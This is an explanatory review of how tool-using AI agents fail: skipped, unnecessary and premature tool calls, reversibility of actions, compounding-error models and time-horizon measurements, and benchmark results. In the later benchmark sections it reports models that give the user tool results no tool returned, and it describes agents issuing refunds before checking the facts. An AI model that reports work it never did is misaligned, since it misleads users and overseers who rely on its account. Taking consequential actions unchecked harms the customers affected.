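# How tool-using AI agents fail: skipped, unnecessary and consequential tool calls in long tasks

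## How tool-using agents work and the ways their calls go wrong

A tool-using agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Its actions are tool calls, structured requests that a program executes, such as a web search, a database lookup, a shell command (an instruction to a computer's operating system) or a payment. Companies use these agents to write software, answer customers and keep records, and a single request can set off hundreds of calls. Agents sometimes skip a necessary call, make an unnecessary one, or take an action with real effects before checking the facts it depends on. In a long task, a mistake near the start can spoil much of what follows. If the mistake changed something outside the conversation, correcting the agent's text does not undo the change.

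### The agent loop

The model itself only writes text. Around it sits the harness, the software that offers it tools, passes on its calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own". The loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a name, a description and the permitted arguments for each.
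2. The model replies with a message for the user or with one or more tool calls.
3. If the reply contains a call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, the text that the model reads before its next choice, and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a call.

Here is a call that looks up one card charge, with its result (the tool name and the order number are illustrative):

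```
Call    {"id": "t1", "name": "get_charge", "input": {"charge_id": "C2"}}
Result  {"id": "t1", "output": {"amount": 49.99, "order": "7731", "status": "paid"}}
```

In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each call has an identifier for matching it to its result, the name of the tool, and the input.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model first requests a shell command that prints the file, and the harness appends the file's text to the prompt before querying the model again. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so a result the model has misread remains in the prompt for every later choice. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. A run's trajectory is the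 full record of its messages, calls and results, in order.

The model sees the developer's description of a tool and the results of its calls, but never the tool's code. If a refund tool also emails the customer and the description doesn't mention this, the model may well send a second email.

### A refund, done well and done badly

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, use a small customer-service task that has room for nearly every kind of error. A customer asks a company to refund a duplicate charge and to confirm that it has done so. An agent that does this correctly takes five steps:

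1. Find the charge in question, C2, among the customer's charges.
2. Confirm that C2 duplicates an earlier charge, C1.
3. Check the amount of C2 and whether it is currently eligible for a refund.
4. Refund C2. The tool returns a refund number, R42.
5. Send the customer a notice that contains R42.

Steps 1 to 3 only read data. Steps 4 and 5 are consequential actions, meaning tool calls that change stored state or have effects outside the agent. The refund has to come before the notice, because the notice needs a number that does not exist until the refund has gone through. The agent also has to look at the right charge, because reading that C1 was for $49.99 establishes nothing about C2, even if the two amounts turn out to match.

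| Error | How it looks in the refund task |
|---|---|
| Skipped call | The agent never checks whether C2 is eligible for a refund. |
| Unnecessary call | It searches the web for a definition of "duplicate charge", which cannot improve the result. |
| Repeated call | It fetches C2 again with the same arguments, although nothing has changed in between. |
| Wrong tool | It calls the tool that cancels an order instead of the one that refunds a charge. |
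| Invented tool | It calls `reverse_duplicate`, which the harness does not offer. |
| Wrong argument | It refunds C1, or enters 94.99 instead of 49.99. |
| Result ignored | The eligibility check comes back negative, and the agent issues the refund anyway. |
| Result made up | It gives the customer a refund number that no tool returned. |
| Premature action | It refunds C2 first and looks for the matching charge afterwards, or never. |
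| Stopping early | It issues the refund and sends no notice, or turns the customer down before looking at the charges. |

Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. A call to an invented tool fails at once, and the agent can use the error message to correct itself. But refunding the wrong charge is a silent failure, because the tool returns a success message and the run continues as if nothing were wrong.

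Premature action is even harder to spot, because the outcome may be correct. If C2 was a duplicate, the right customer receives the right sum, and only the trajectory shows that the agent had not confirmed that the charge was a duplicate before it issued the refund. Lin and colleagues call such a refund unsupported and count it as a failure. That seems right, since an agent that refunds without checking will do the same for the next customer, whose second charge may be genuine.

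One event can also fit two labels. An agent that refunds C2 without the duplicate check has both skipped a call and acted prematurely, and the label recorded depends on the study's classification scheme.

### How researchers sort the errors

An early scheme came from Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ToolScan*, a benchmark from Salesforce that first appeared under the name *SpecTool*. It has seven error types:

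- too few calls to complete the request
- a wrong argument value, or a required argument left out
- an invented argument name
- an argument of the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects true or false
- the exact same call again
- an invented function name
- a call in the wrong format

The most common error was making too few calls. In one example, GPT-4 was asked for details of the film *Endgame* and for the services that stream it in the United States. It looked up the film but never called the tool for streaming services.

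The benchmark's seven labels have lasted better than its scores, which come from only 150 queries and models that are now old. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 53% in the first version of the paper to 70% in the revised one, while its score for making enough calls fell from 0.83 to 0.59.

ToolScan's harness can catch four of the seven error types before a call runs, because a bad format, an invented function, an invented argument name and a wrong argument type all violate the tool's published description. A wrong value doesn't violate the description, so detecting one requires knowing what the right calls would have been, as does detecting a missing call. Kokane and colleagues had people annotate the acceptable call sequences for each query.

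Later schemes fill gaps in this list. ToolScan has no separate type for choosing a real but unsuitable tool, though Kokane and colleagues mention confusion between similar tools as one reason for too few calls. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) separates choosing the wrong tool from inventing one and adds errors that originate in the environment. ToolScan also covers only errors in the call itself, while *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, has a category for misreading a correct result, such as taking a 2018 case to be from 2008. *ToolFailBench* (2026) distinguishes ignoring results from fabricating information. None of these four schemes has a separate type for a correct action taken too soon.

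Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, work at a much coarser scale. They collected more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers and merged them into six clusters:

- errors in calling tools and filling in arguments
- failures of planning, especially under several constraints at once
- decline over long tasks as the context fills up
- failures of coordination between agents
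- safety and security failures, under attack or under vague instructions
- problems with the validity of the measurements themselves

All seven ToolScan types fall inside the first cluster, and the sixth cluster concerns the tests rather than the agents. Albayaydh and colleagues describe their work as a narrative synthesis and grant that another team might draw the boundaries elsewhere. For example, if an agent issues the refund and then forgets the notice, the error would count as "too few calls" in ToolScan, but the synthesis could place it under tool use, planning or long-task decline, depending on its cause. Counts from studies with different schemes therefore cannot be added together to get an overall error rate.

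### Whether the task needs a call

Skipped and unnecessary calls are the two ways of getting one decision wrong.

| | Agent makes the call | Agent does not make the call |
|---|---|---|
| Task needs the call | Correct call | Skipped call |
| Task does not need the call | Unnecessary call | Correct restraint |

A developer can reduce skipped tool calls by accepting more unnecessary ones, and vice versa. An agent can avoid all skipped calls by calling a tool at every opportunity, or all unnecessary calls by having no tools, so neither error rate is very informative on its own.

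Some tasks require a tool whichever model is used. No model can know a customer's charges from its training, or issue a refund without a tool. For arithmetic or general knowledge, the need depends on the model, since one model may reliably do a sum without a tool that another gets wrong. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines need separately for each model. Among small Qwen and Llama models, the decision whether to call a tool did not match the model's own need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions.

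Whether an agent needs a call is also a separate question from whether the call helps. An agent may need a fact that its search tool cannot find, and an unneeded call may do harm if its result misleads the agent. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) measures need and usefulness separately. It found that several models called a calculator on nearly every problem in a set of synthetic sums, including problems where the call made the answer worse.

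Sometimes the agent should ask the user for missing information instead of calling a tool or answering. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) include such tasks in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*. For example, if the customer has three suspicious charges and has not said which one they mean, the agent should ask rather than guess. Albayaydh and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that models tend to fill such gaps with plausible invented values.

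### Reading, acting and undoing

The two-by-two table leaves out the consequences of each call, which vary widely. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare two calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong: a search, which is easy to repeat, and a money transfer that nobody can reverse. They propose multiplying the probability of error by the size of the consequence, which gives the transfer a higher score than the search.

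How bad an error is depends partly on what it takes to repair. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, put calls that only read, such as a database query, in a class of their own, because they leave nothing to undo. They divide the rest into three:

- A reversible action has an exact inverse. An agent that has created a file can delete it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make up for it at some cost. A traveller can cancel a booked ticket and pay the fee.
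- An irreversible action allows no compensation, or only at a prohibitive price. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

The division follows 1980s database research on "sagas", long transactions in which each step has a compensating step in case a later one fails. *Task-State Governance* (2026) applies the division to agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. Ticking a box on a form is reversible until someone submits the form, a cancellation message can compensate for a mistaken notification, and deleting an account's archives is irreversible.

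An action can be irreversible even when an undo command exists. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must have the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. When they tested restoring files from saved copies, restoring the whole file also erased later work in all eight cases where a second edit had followed the agent's.

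Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that 20 servers offer to agents. They classed 333 as having no external effects, 115 as irreversible and the other 88 as in between. These labels are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more severe class.

Researchers disagree even about how to classify the notice in the refund task. Zhai and colleagues consider a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible because deleting the message does not make the reader forget it. Which classification is better probably depends on the content. A correction fixes a wrong refund number, but it doesn't help a customer whose medical record was sent to a stranger.

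Whether a call can be undone also depends on timing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible, a released payment as irreversible, and an email the agent drafts for a person to send as fully reversible.

That last case shows how a consequential action differs from a wrong answer. A person can check a wrong answer before acting on it. But unless the operator has added an approval step, the harness executes a consequential call when it arrives, so the action has taken effect before anyone can review it or read the agent's closing message. Zhai and colleagues point out that a harness can always remove a mistake from the agent's context, but can restore the outside world only as far as the actions allow. For example, a better model may avoid sending the wrong email, but it can't reverse the sending of one.

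Evidence about these errors comes from several sources. Theoretical work calculates how small chances of error combine over many steps, but the results depend on assumptions about how one error affects the next. Benchmarks measure skipped and unnecessary calls on tasks with known answers, while researchers look for the causes by probing a model's internal activity and running training experiments. Simulated workplaces add records and rules, which make it possible to test whether an agent acts too soon. In other experiments, researchers lengthen a task or plant an error in its history to measure the effect of each change separately. Researchers also go through failed runs step by step to find the first mistake, which requires judgment. Logs cover everyday use but seldom record whether a call was necessary. Incident reports show that a harm occurred, but not how often such harms occur. Security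 tests measure how an agent behaves when someone tries to mislead it, and trials of safeguards measure how many bad actions a check stops and how much useful work it delays.

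## What theory says about small errors over many steps

The simplest model of a long task treats it as a chain of steps that must all go right. Suppose the task has n steps, the agent does each one correctly with the same probability p (its per-step accuracy), the steps are independent of one another, and the agent can't repair a mistake. Its chance of completing the task is then p multiplied by itself n times:

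success over n steps = pⁿ

Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen probability of success, s, and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the agent completes with that probability:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Per-step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
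| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the five-step refund in 95% of cases, but it fails most 100-step tasks and more than 99% of 500-step tasks. When errors are rare, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the length ten times greater. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in a test of single steps, yet it raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 693. Whether such gains matter more than the failures on long tasks depends on whether accuracy improves faster than people lengthen the tasks they give agents.

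The formula may be too pessimistic for real runs, because some steps don't matter and an agent can often try again after an error message. But a misread result stays in the context and can mislead the agent at every later step. The steps then aren't independent, and the formula may be too optimistic.

### When one mistake leads to others

The classic analysis of dependent errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. The recordings cover only the situations the expert encountered. If a program trained this way to steer a car drifts towards the edge of the road, it is in a situation missing from a careful driver's recordings, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong too.

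Ross and Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. In the form given by *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), H is the number of steps and ε is the probability of guessing the expert's action wrongly at each state. The learner's extra cost, compared with the expert's, is then at most of the order of H or εH², whichever is smaller. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1).
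2. In the worst case the learner is completely lost from then on, and pays for all H − t + 1 remaining steps.
3. Adding up these costs over every possible t gives about εH²/2, as long as errors are rare enough that most runs have none.

With one error per thousand steps, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each error lost only the step where it occurred, the expected loss would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2 steps.

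A remedy came from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced a method called DAGGER. It trains the learner to do well in the situations that its own actions produce, with an expert available to show what to do there. Under the method's guarantee, mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the task. Its tests included steering in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.*

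However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case no method can do better than squared growth, even if the learner can consult the expert while it acts. The results are compatible because learning how to recover helps only when the task allows recovery.

The bound is an upper limit, so errors may accumulate more slowly in language-model agents. These agents may face a similar mismatch, since they learn partly from text that people wrote and then continue a transcript containing their own mistakes. Training on their own runs should reduce this mismatch. Experiments that plant errors in a run's history can measure how much an earlier mistake raises the chance of the next one.

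### Task length in human time

Testing any of this on real work requires a measure of task length. Counting steps works poorly, because one step may print a file and another may write a whole program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the time a skilled human takes to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks, averages the times of their successful attempts, and runs the agent six times on each task. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

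The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than humans do. METR's tasks are coherent pieces of work, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, in which later parts depend on earlier ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, although they would be one if all that mattered was getting every step right.

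Time horizons have grown very quickly. METR gives 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which it added in August 2025. By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about a human work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

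The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. When METR (2026) introduced an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different treatments of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

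A horizon measured in one field is also a poor predictor of the horizon in another. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. An agent that can write software for hours may therefore be much less dependable when working through a company's refund screens.

### From half-lives to falling hazards

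Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's curves. It assumes that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that if it has not already failed, its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is always the same. Task length is measured in the minutes a human would need. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success halves with each additional half-life, which is the same as the 50% horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

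The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes from METR's report. The GPT-5 ratio is 0.18, well below the predicted 0.32.

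Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts which must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. Humans didn't fit the constant-hazard curve. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict less than 1% success on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

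Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as the task goes on. The chance of success at length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the overall scale. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton read this as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go instead of accumulating errors.

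This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that agents' hazards probably fall during a task. A falling hazard implies better performance than a constant one on tasks longer than an agent's 50% horizon, and worse performance on shorter tasks. For GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a k of 0.6, the value around which Ord saw the models cluster, implies about seven seconds.

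Neither number deserves much trust. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, each doing better on seven models, and they differ only at the extremes. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. Hamilton estimates that if failures on easy tasks are as rare as one in ten thousand, distinguishing the curves would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR's set has 228 tasks. Nobody has measured the high-reliability end of the curve, which matters most for an agent that issues refunds.

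Human minutes may also be the wrong unit for a hazard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data, rather than assuming, how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If the hazard per human minute were constant, a 30-minute task should carry fifteen times the risk of a 2-minute one. They also concluded that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

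### Differences between tasks

More fundamentally, it is difficult to infer from these curves how an agent's hazard changes during a run. METR's data record only whether an agent completed each task, and the tasks at one length are different from those at another. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average hazard falls with length even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as a run continues. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that it undermines the revision.

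A made-up example shows how the effect arises. Half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes, the other half have a half-life of 100 minutes, and each task's hazard is constant over time.

| Minutes of human time | Runs that have not failed | Share of those on the harder tasks | Average hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 72% | 35% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 47% | 13% | 1.5% |
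| 60 | 34% | 2% | 0.8% |

The average hazard falls by almost four fifths over the hour, even though each task's hazard stays constant. Runs on the harder tasks fail early, so nearly all the remaining runs are on the easier ones.

Zhao proves a more general result for a model where tasks differ in difficulty but share one pattern of hazard over time. In this model, a Weibull fit with k = 0.6 shows only that k within each task is at least 0.6. It could be 1, which means a constant hazard, or 2, which means a steeply rising one. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle which, because different mixtures of tasks can produce exactly the same curve. Tasks do differ a great deal in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

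Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as the task goes on. If the hazard is constant, four runs of a 15-minute task carry as much risk between them as one run of an equally difficult hour-long task. The length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, however much the tasks differ. It should be shorter than that if hazards fall within tasks and longer if they rise. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the ordinary horizon was on average only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-run horizon, rather than four times, which points towards rising hazards.

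Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data found no sign of falling hazards. In the main analysis of the newer task set, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models. But they did so for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that humans had timed, so the finding of rising hazards depends heavily on METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans.

It also depends on several assumptions about the runs and the tasks. The hardest to defend is that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be as a separate short task. This could easily be false, because a long programming task may start with more code to read, and a long customer-service task with more charges to sort through. An apparent rise in the hazard during a run may then only mean that long tasks are harder from the start. These two explanations usually can't be told apart from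 success at the end of a task. Zhao proposes using tasks of different lengths that share the same opening steps, and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. In controlled experiments of this kind, the assumption failed.

So the evidence for Ord's revision is weaker than it seemed, but the original half-life model hasn't been re-established either. Human review is most useful near the start of a run if hazards fall as the run goes on, and later if they rise.

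### Repair and irreversible actions

A hazard estimated from completed tasks counts only the mistakes that the agent failed to put right. An agent that rarely errs and one that errs often but repairs nearly everything can therefore have the same horizon. Separating the two requires one more term in the simple model. If e is the chance that a step goes wrong and r is the share of errors that the agent repairs, then:

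chance of no unrepaired error over n steps = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 1% chance of going wrong. If the agent can't repair errors, a 100-step run has a 37% chance of ending without one. If it can repair nine errors in ten without making new ones, the chance of no irreparable error rises to about 90%. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would produce the same gain.

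An agent can only repair errors it notices, and silent failures give it no sign that anything went wrong. If the agent detects only half of its errors and repairs nine in ten of those, the chance of a clean run is 58%. Skipping a call can do damage even when the next step happens to be right, because the call may have been the agent's only chance to discover an earlier mistake.

For irreversible actions r is zero, so the pessimistic formula still holds. If an agent takes ten irreversible actions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is about 90%. That is about the same risk as a hundred steps with the same error rate when the agent repairs 90% of its errors. In a long task, the number of irreversible actions may matter more than the total number of steps.

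When errors can be repaired, extra calls also add only a small risk. In the pⁿ model, each one is another chance to fail, so even a helpful check before acting adds some risk. Suppose the agent adds one read-only check before each of the ten irreversible actions, and each check stops half of the errors it is meant to catch. Even if the checks go wrong as often as other repairable steps, the chance that everything goes right increases from 90% to 94%. Repeating a check that can't find anything new still adds the small risk but has no benefit.

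The inputs to any formula have to come from observing agents: how often they err, whether one error makes the next more likely, how many errors they notice, and how many of their actions are irreversible. These will probably differ between a coding agent that can restore yesterday's files and a customer-service agent whose refunds go out immediately.

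## Benchmark tests of whether a model calls a tool when it should

The simplest tests of tool use examine one decision at a time. A researcher gives a model a question and some tools, then records whether it calls one and what it does with the result. There are no earlier steps to mislead the model, so a mistake comes from the decision or from the model's use of the result.

### How ToolFailBench separates the errors

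*ToolFailBench*, which appeared in July 2026, contains 1,000 such questions, 200 each from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model has nine tools in each field, such as a stock-quote tool or a case-law search. Of the 1,000 questions, 750 need a tool, and the other 250 are controls that do not.

The tools are simulated and return prepared values. For the 750 questions that need a tool, the prepared value contradicts what the model probably learned in training. For example, a tool returns a stock price of $247.83 when the training data would suggest about $180. An answer of $247.83 shows that the model used the result. If the tool also returned $180, that answer could have come from either the result or the training data. The contradiction can't cause a skipped call, because the model receives the value only after calling the tool.

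If the model calls a tool, the harness returns the prepared value, switches the tools off and asks for a final answer. Each run then receives one label:

| Type of question | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a tool | Correct | The model called the expected tool and used its result. |
| Needs a tool | Call skipped | No valid call ran. This includes refusals and calls that the model only wrote out as text in its answer. |
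| Needs a tool | Result ignored | The model called the tool, but its answer does not reflect the result. |
| Needs a tool | Data invented | The model called the tool and added figures, names or dates that the tool had not returned. |
| Needs no tool | Correct | The model answered correctly without a call. |
| Needs no tool | Unnecessary call | The model called a tool. |
| Needs no tool | Wrong answer | The model made no call and answered incorrectly. |

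The label is the majority vote of three raters. One is a fixed program that looks for an executed call in the record and for the expected value in the answer. It can mistake a faithful paraphrase for an error, so two language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, also label every run. The models use the same definitions, but one follows a decision tree and the other first looks for evidence in the run. In the 1.5% of judgements where all three raters disagreed, the program's label was used. The two models overruled the program in 8.4% of judgements. Overall agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lowest in finance, at 0.51.

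Under their instructions, both model judges label a run "call skipped" if the expected tool is missing from its calls, even if the tested model called a different tool. The two judges can outvote the program, so the skip rates probably include some runs in which the model chose the wrong tool.

### Results for 19 models

The first four columns of figures below cover the questions that needed a tool, and the last covers the controls. These are eight of the 19 models in the ranking:

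| Model | Clean use | Call skipped | Result ignored | Data invented | Unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
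| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok 4.3 ranked first, with clean tool use on 86.33% of the questions that needed a tool, but its lead over the next model could easily be due to chance. Skipping the tool call was the main failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and skip rates ranged from 11.8% to 28.5%. Apart from the two Llama models, the models ignored a tool's result on at most 5.5% of these questions and invented data on at most 2.4%.

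Models with nearly the same score can fail in different ways. GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3.6-27B both used tools cleanly about 79% of the time, but GPT-5.4-Mini ignored tool results eight times as often, while Qwen3.6-27B skipped more calls. A check that compares the answer with the tool's result would therefore help GPT-5.4-Mini more.

Seventeen of the 19 models made an unnecessary call on at most 1.6% of the controls. The other two, both older Llama 3.1 models, did so on 78% and 98%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the similarly large Qwen2.5-72B made no unnecessary calls. The Llama models also skipped necessary calls despite calling tools so often, although some of their recorded skips may be calls to the wrong tool.

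The prompt probably explains much of the good performance on the controls. In the finance version, Soni, who built the benchmark, tells the model to call a tool whenever the user asks for a specific value and to answer directly when the user wants a concept explained. The prompt also labels as extremely important the rule that the tool's result overrides memory. The low rates of unnecessary calls therefore show that most models can follow a clear rule about when to call a tool, but not that they would work out such a rule themselves. The skipped calls are more worrying because the prompt explicitly told the models not to answer from memory.

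Soni describes the benchmark as a diagnostic rather than a simulation of agents in real use. Each question gives the model only one opportunity to call a tool, so the benchmark can't test whether a model can chain several tools or recover from an earlier mistake. The tools also change nothing outside the test, so the benchmark can't test for premature actions. Soni adds that failure rates may differ in other fields, that the two model judges may share blind spots, and that future models may train on the published questions.

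These scores should not be treated as per-step accuracies in a long task. With the best model's 86.33%, the pⁿ formula gives a 23% chance of ten uses in a row without an error. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and a model that skips one stock lookup may skip similar ones for the same reason. Real tasks may also contain easier calls than these questions, or give the agent a second chance to make a missed call.

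### Tools that get in the way

The prompt's importance is clearer in an experiment that gave models no guidance about when to call a tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 simple questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not answer them. For example, a model with a tool for current weather had to name the layer of the atmosphere that contains most weather.

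The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool, but only 63.5% when the useless tool was available. In many of the failures, the model didn't call the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. It could identify an anemometer when it had no tool, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

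This model would score almost perfectly on a benchmark that checks only for unnecessary calls. *ToolFailBench* would catch the error because it labels wrong answers without a call separately. The 17 models that rarely made unnecessary calls also answered more than 95% of *ToolFailBench*'s controls correctly, probably partly because they were instructed to answer conceptual questions directly.

In Paturi and colleagues' experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available, while Llama 3.3 70B called the tool on 76% of the questions and its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 38.0%. When the researchers added a short instruction that tools are optional and do not limit which questions the model may answer, Llama's score rose to 83.6% and Flash-Lite's to 64.4%.

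The instruction also made GPT-OSS 20B call the tool less often on questions that did need it, with the rate falling from 94.4% to 72.4%. The rates of unnecessary and skipped calls both depend heavily on a few words in the prompt, which is one reason studies disagree on how common unnecessary calls are. Paturi and colleagues ran each question only once per condition and used a Gemini model to judge the answers, but neither weakness is likely to explain a fall of 76 percentage points.

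### Tool results that no tool returned

Soni ran 22 models but left three out of the ranking. One produced garbled output, and the other two, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no clean calls on the questions that needed a tool. Several of their answers credited a named tool and gave plausible values, although no tool had returned anything. The prompt requires answers to begin with "Per" and the tool's name, so the models may have copied the format without making the call. The harness may also have failed to recognise calls that mistral-7b attempted.

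Such answers aren't limited to two small models. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. It used a fixed rule to count the runs in which a model reported a tool result although no call had run. The rate was zero for GPT-4o, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. The rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

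The harness caused some of the missing calls. When a model wrote a call and a final answer in the same reply, the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Among the commercial models, this happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which no call was executed. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs with this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its native format for calling tools. An operator could therefore prevent many invented results by making the harness run any call before it accepts an answer.

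Scoring an answer by its wording can miss the problem entirely. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 63.4% of tasks under a crude test that looked for words from a reference text. It passed 5.6% when Gurram checked which calls had run, with what arguments, and whether the answer matched their results. In the refund task, the crude test could accept a notice with an invented refund number, as long as the notice mentioned the right customer.

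### Need, utility and affordability

*ToolFailBench* decides in advance which questions need a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* instead determines this for each model by running every question in three ways: without a tool, with a forced call, and with the model free to choose. The researchers define three quantities:

- **Need.** A model needs help with a question if it scores poorly without the tool.
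- **Utility.** This is the model's score with a forced call minus its score without the tool. It is negative when the call makes the answer worse.
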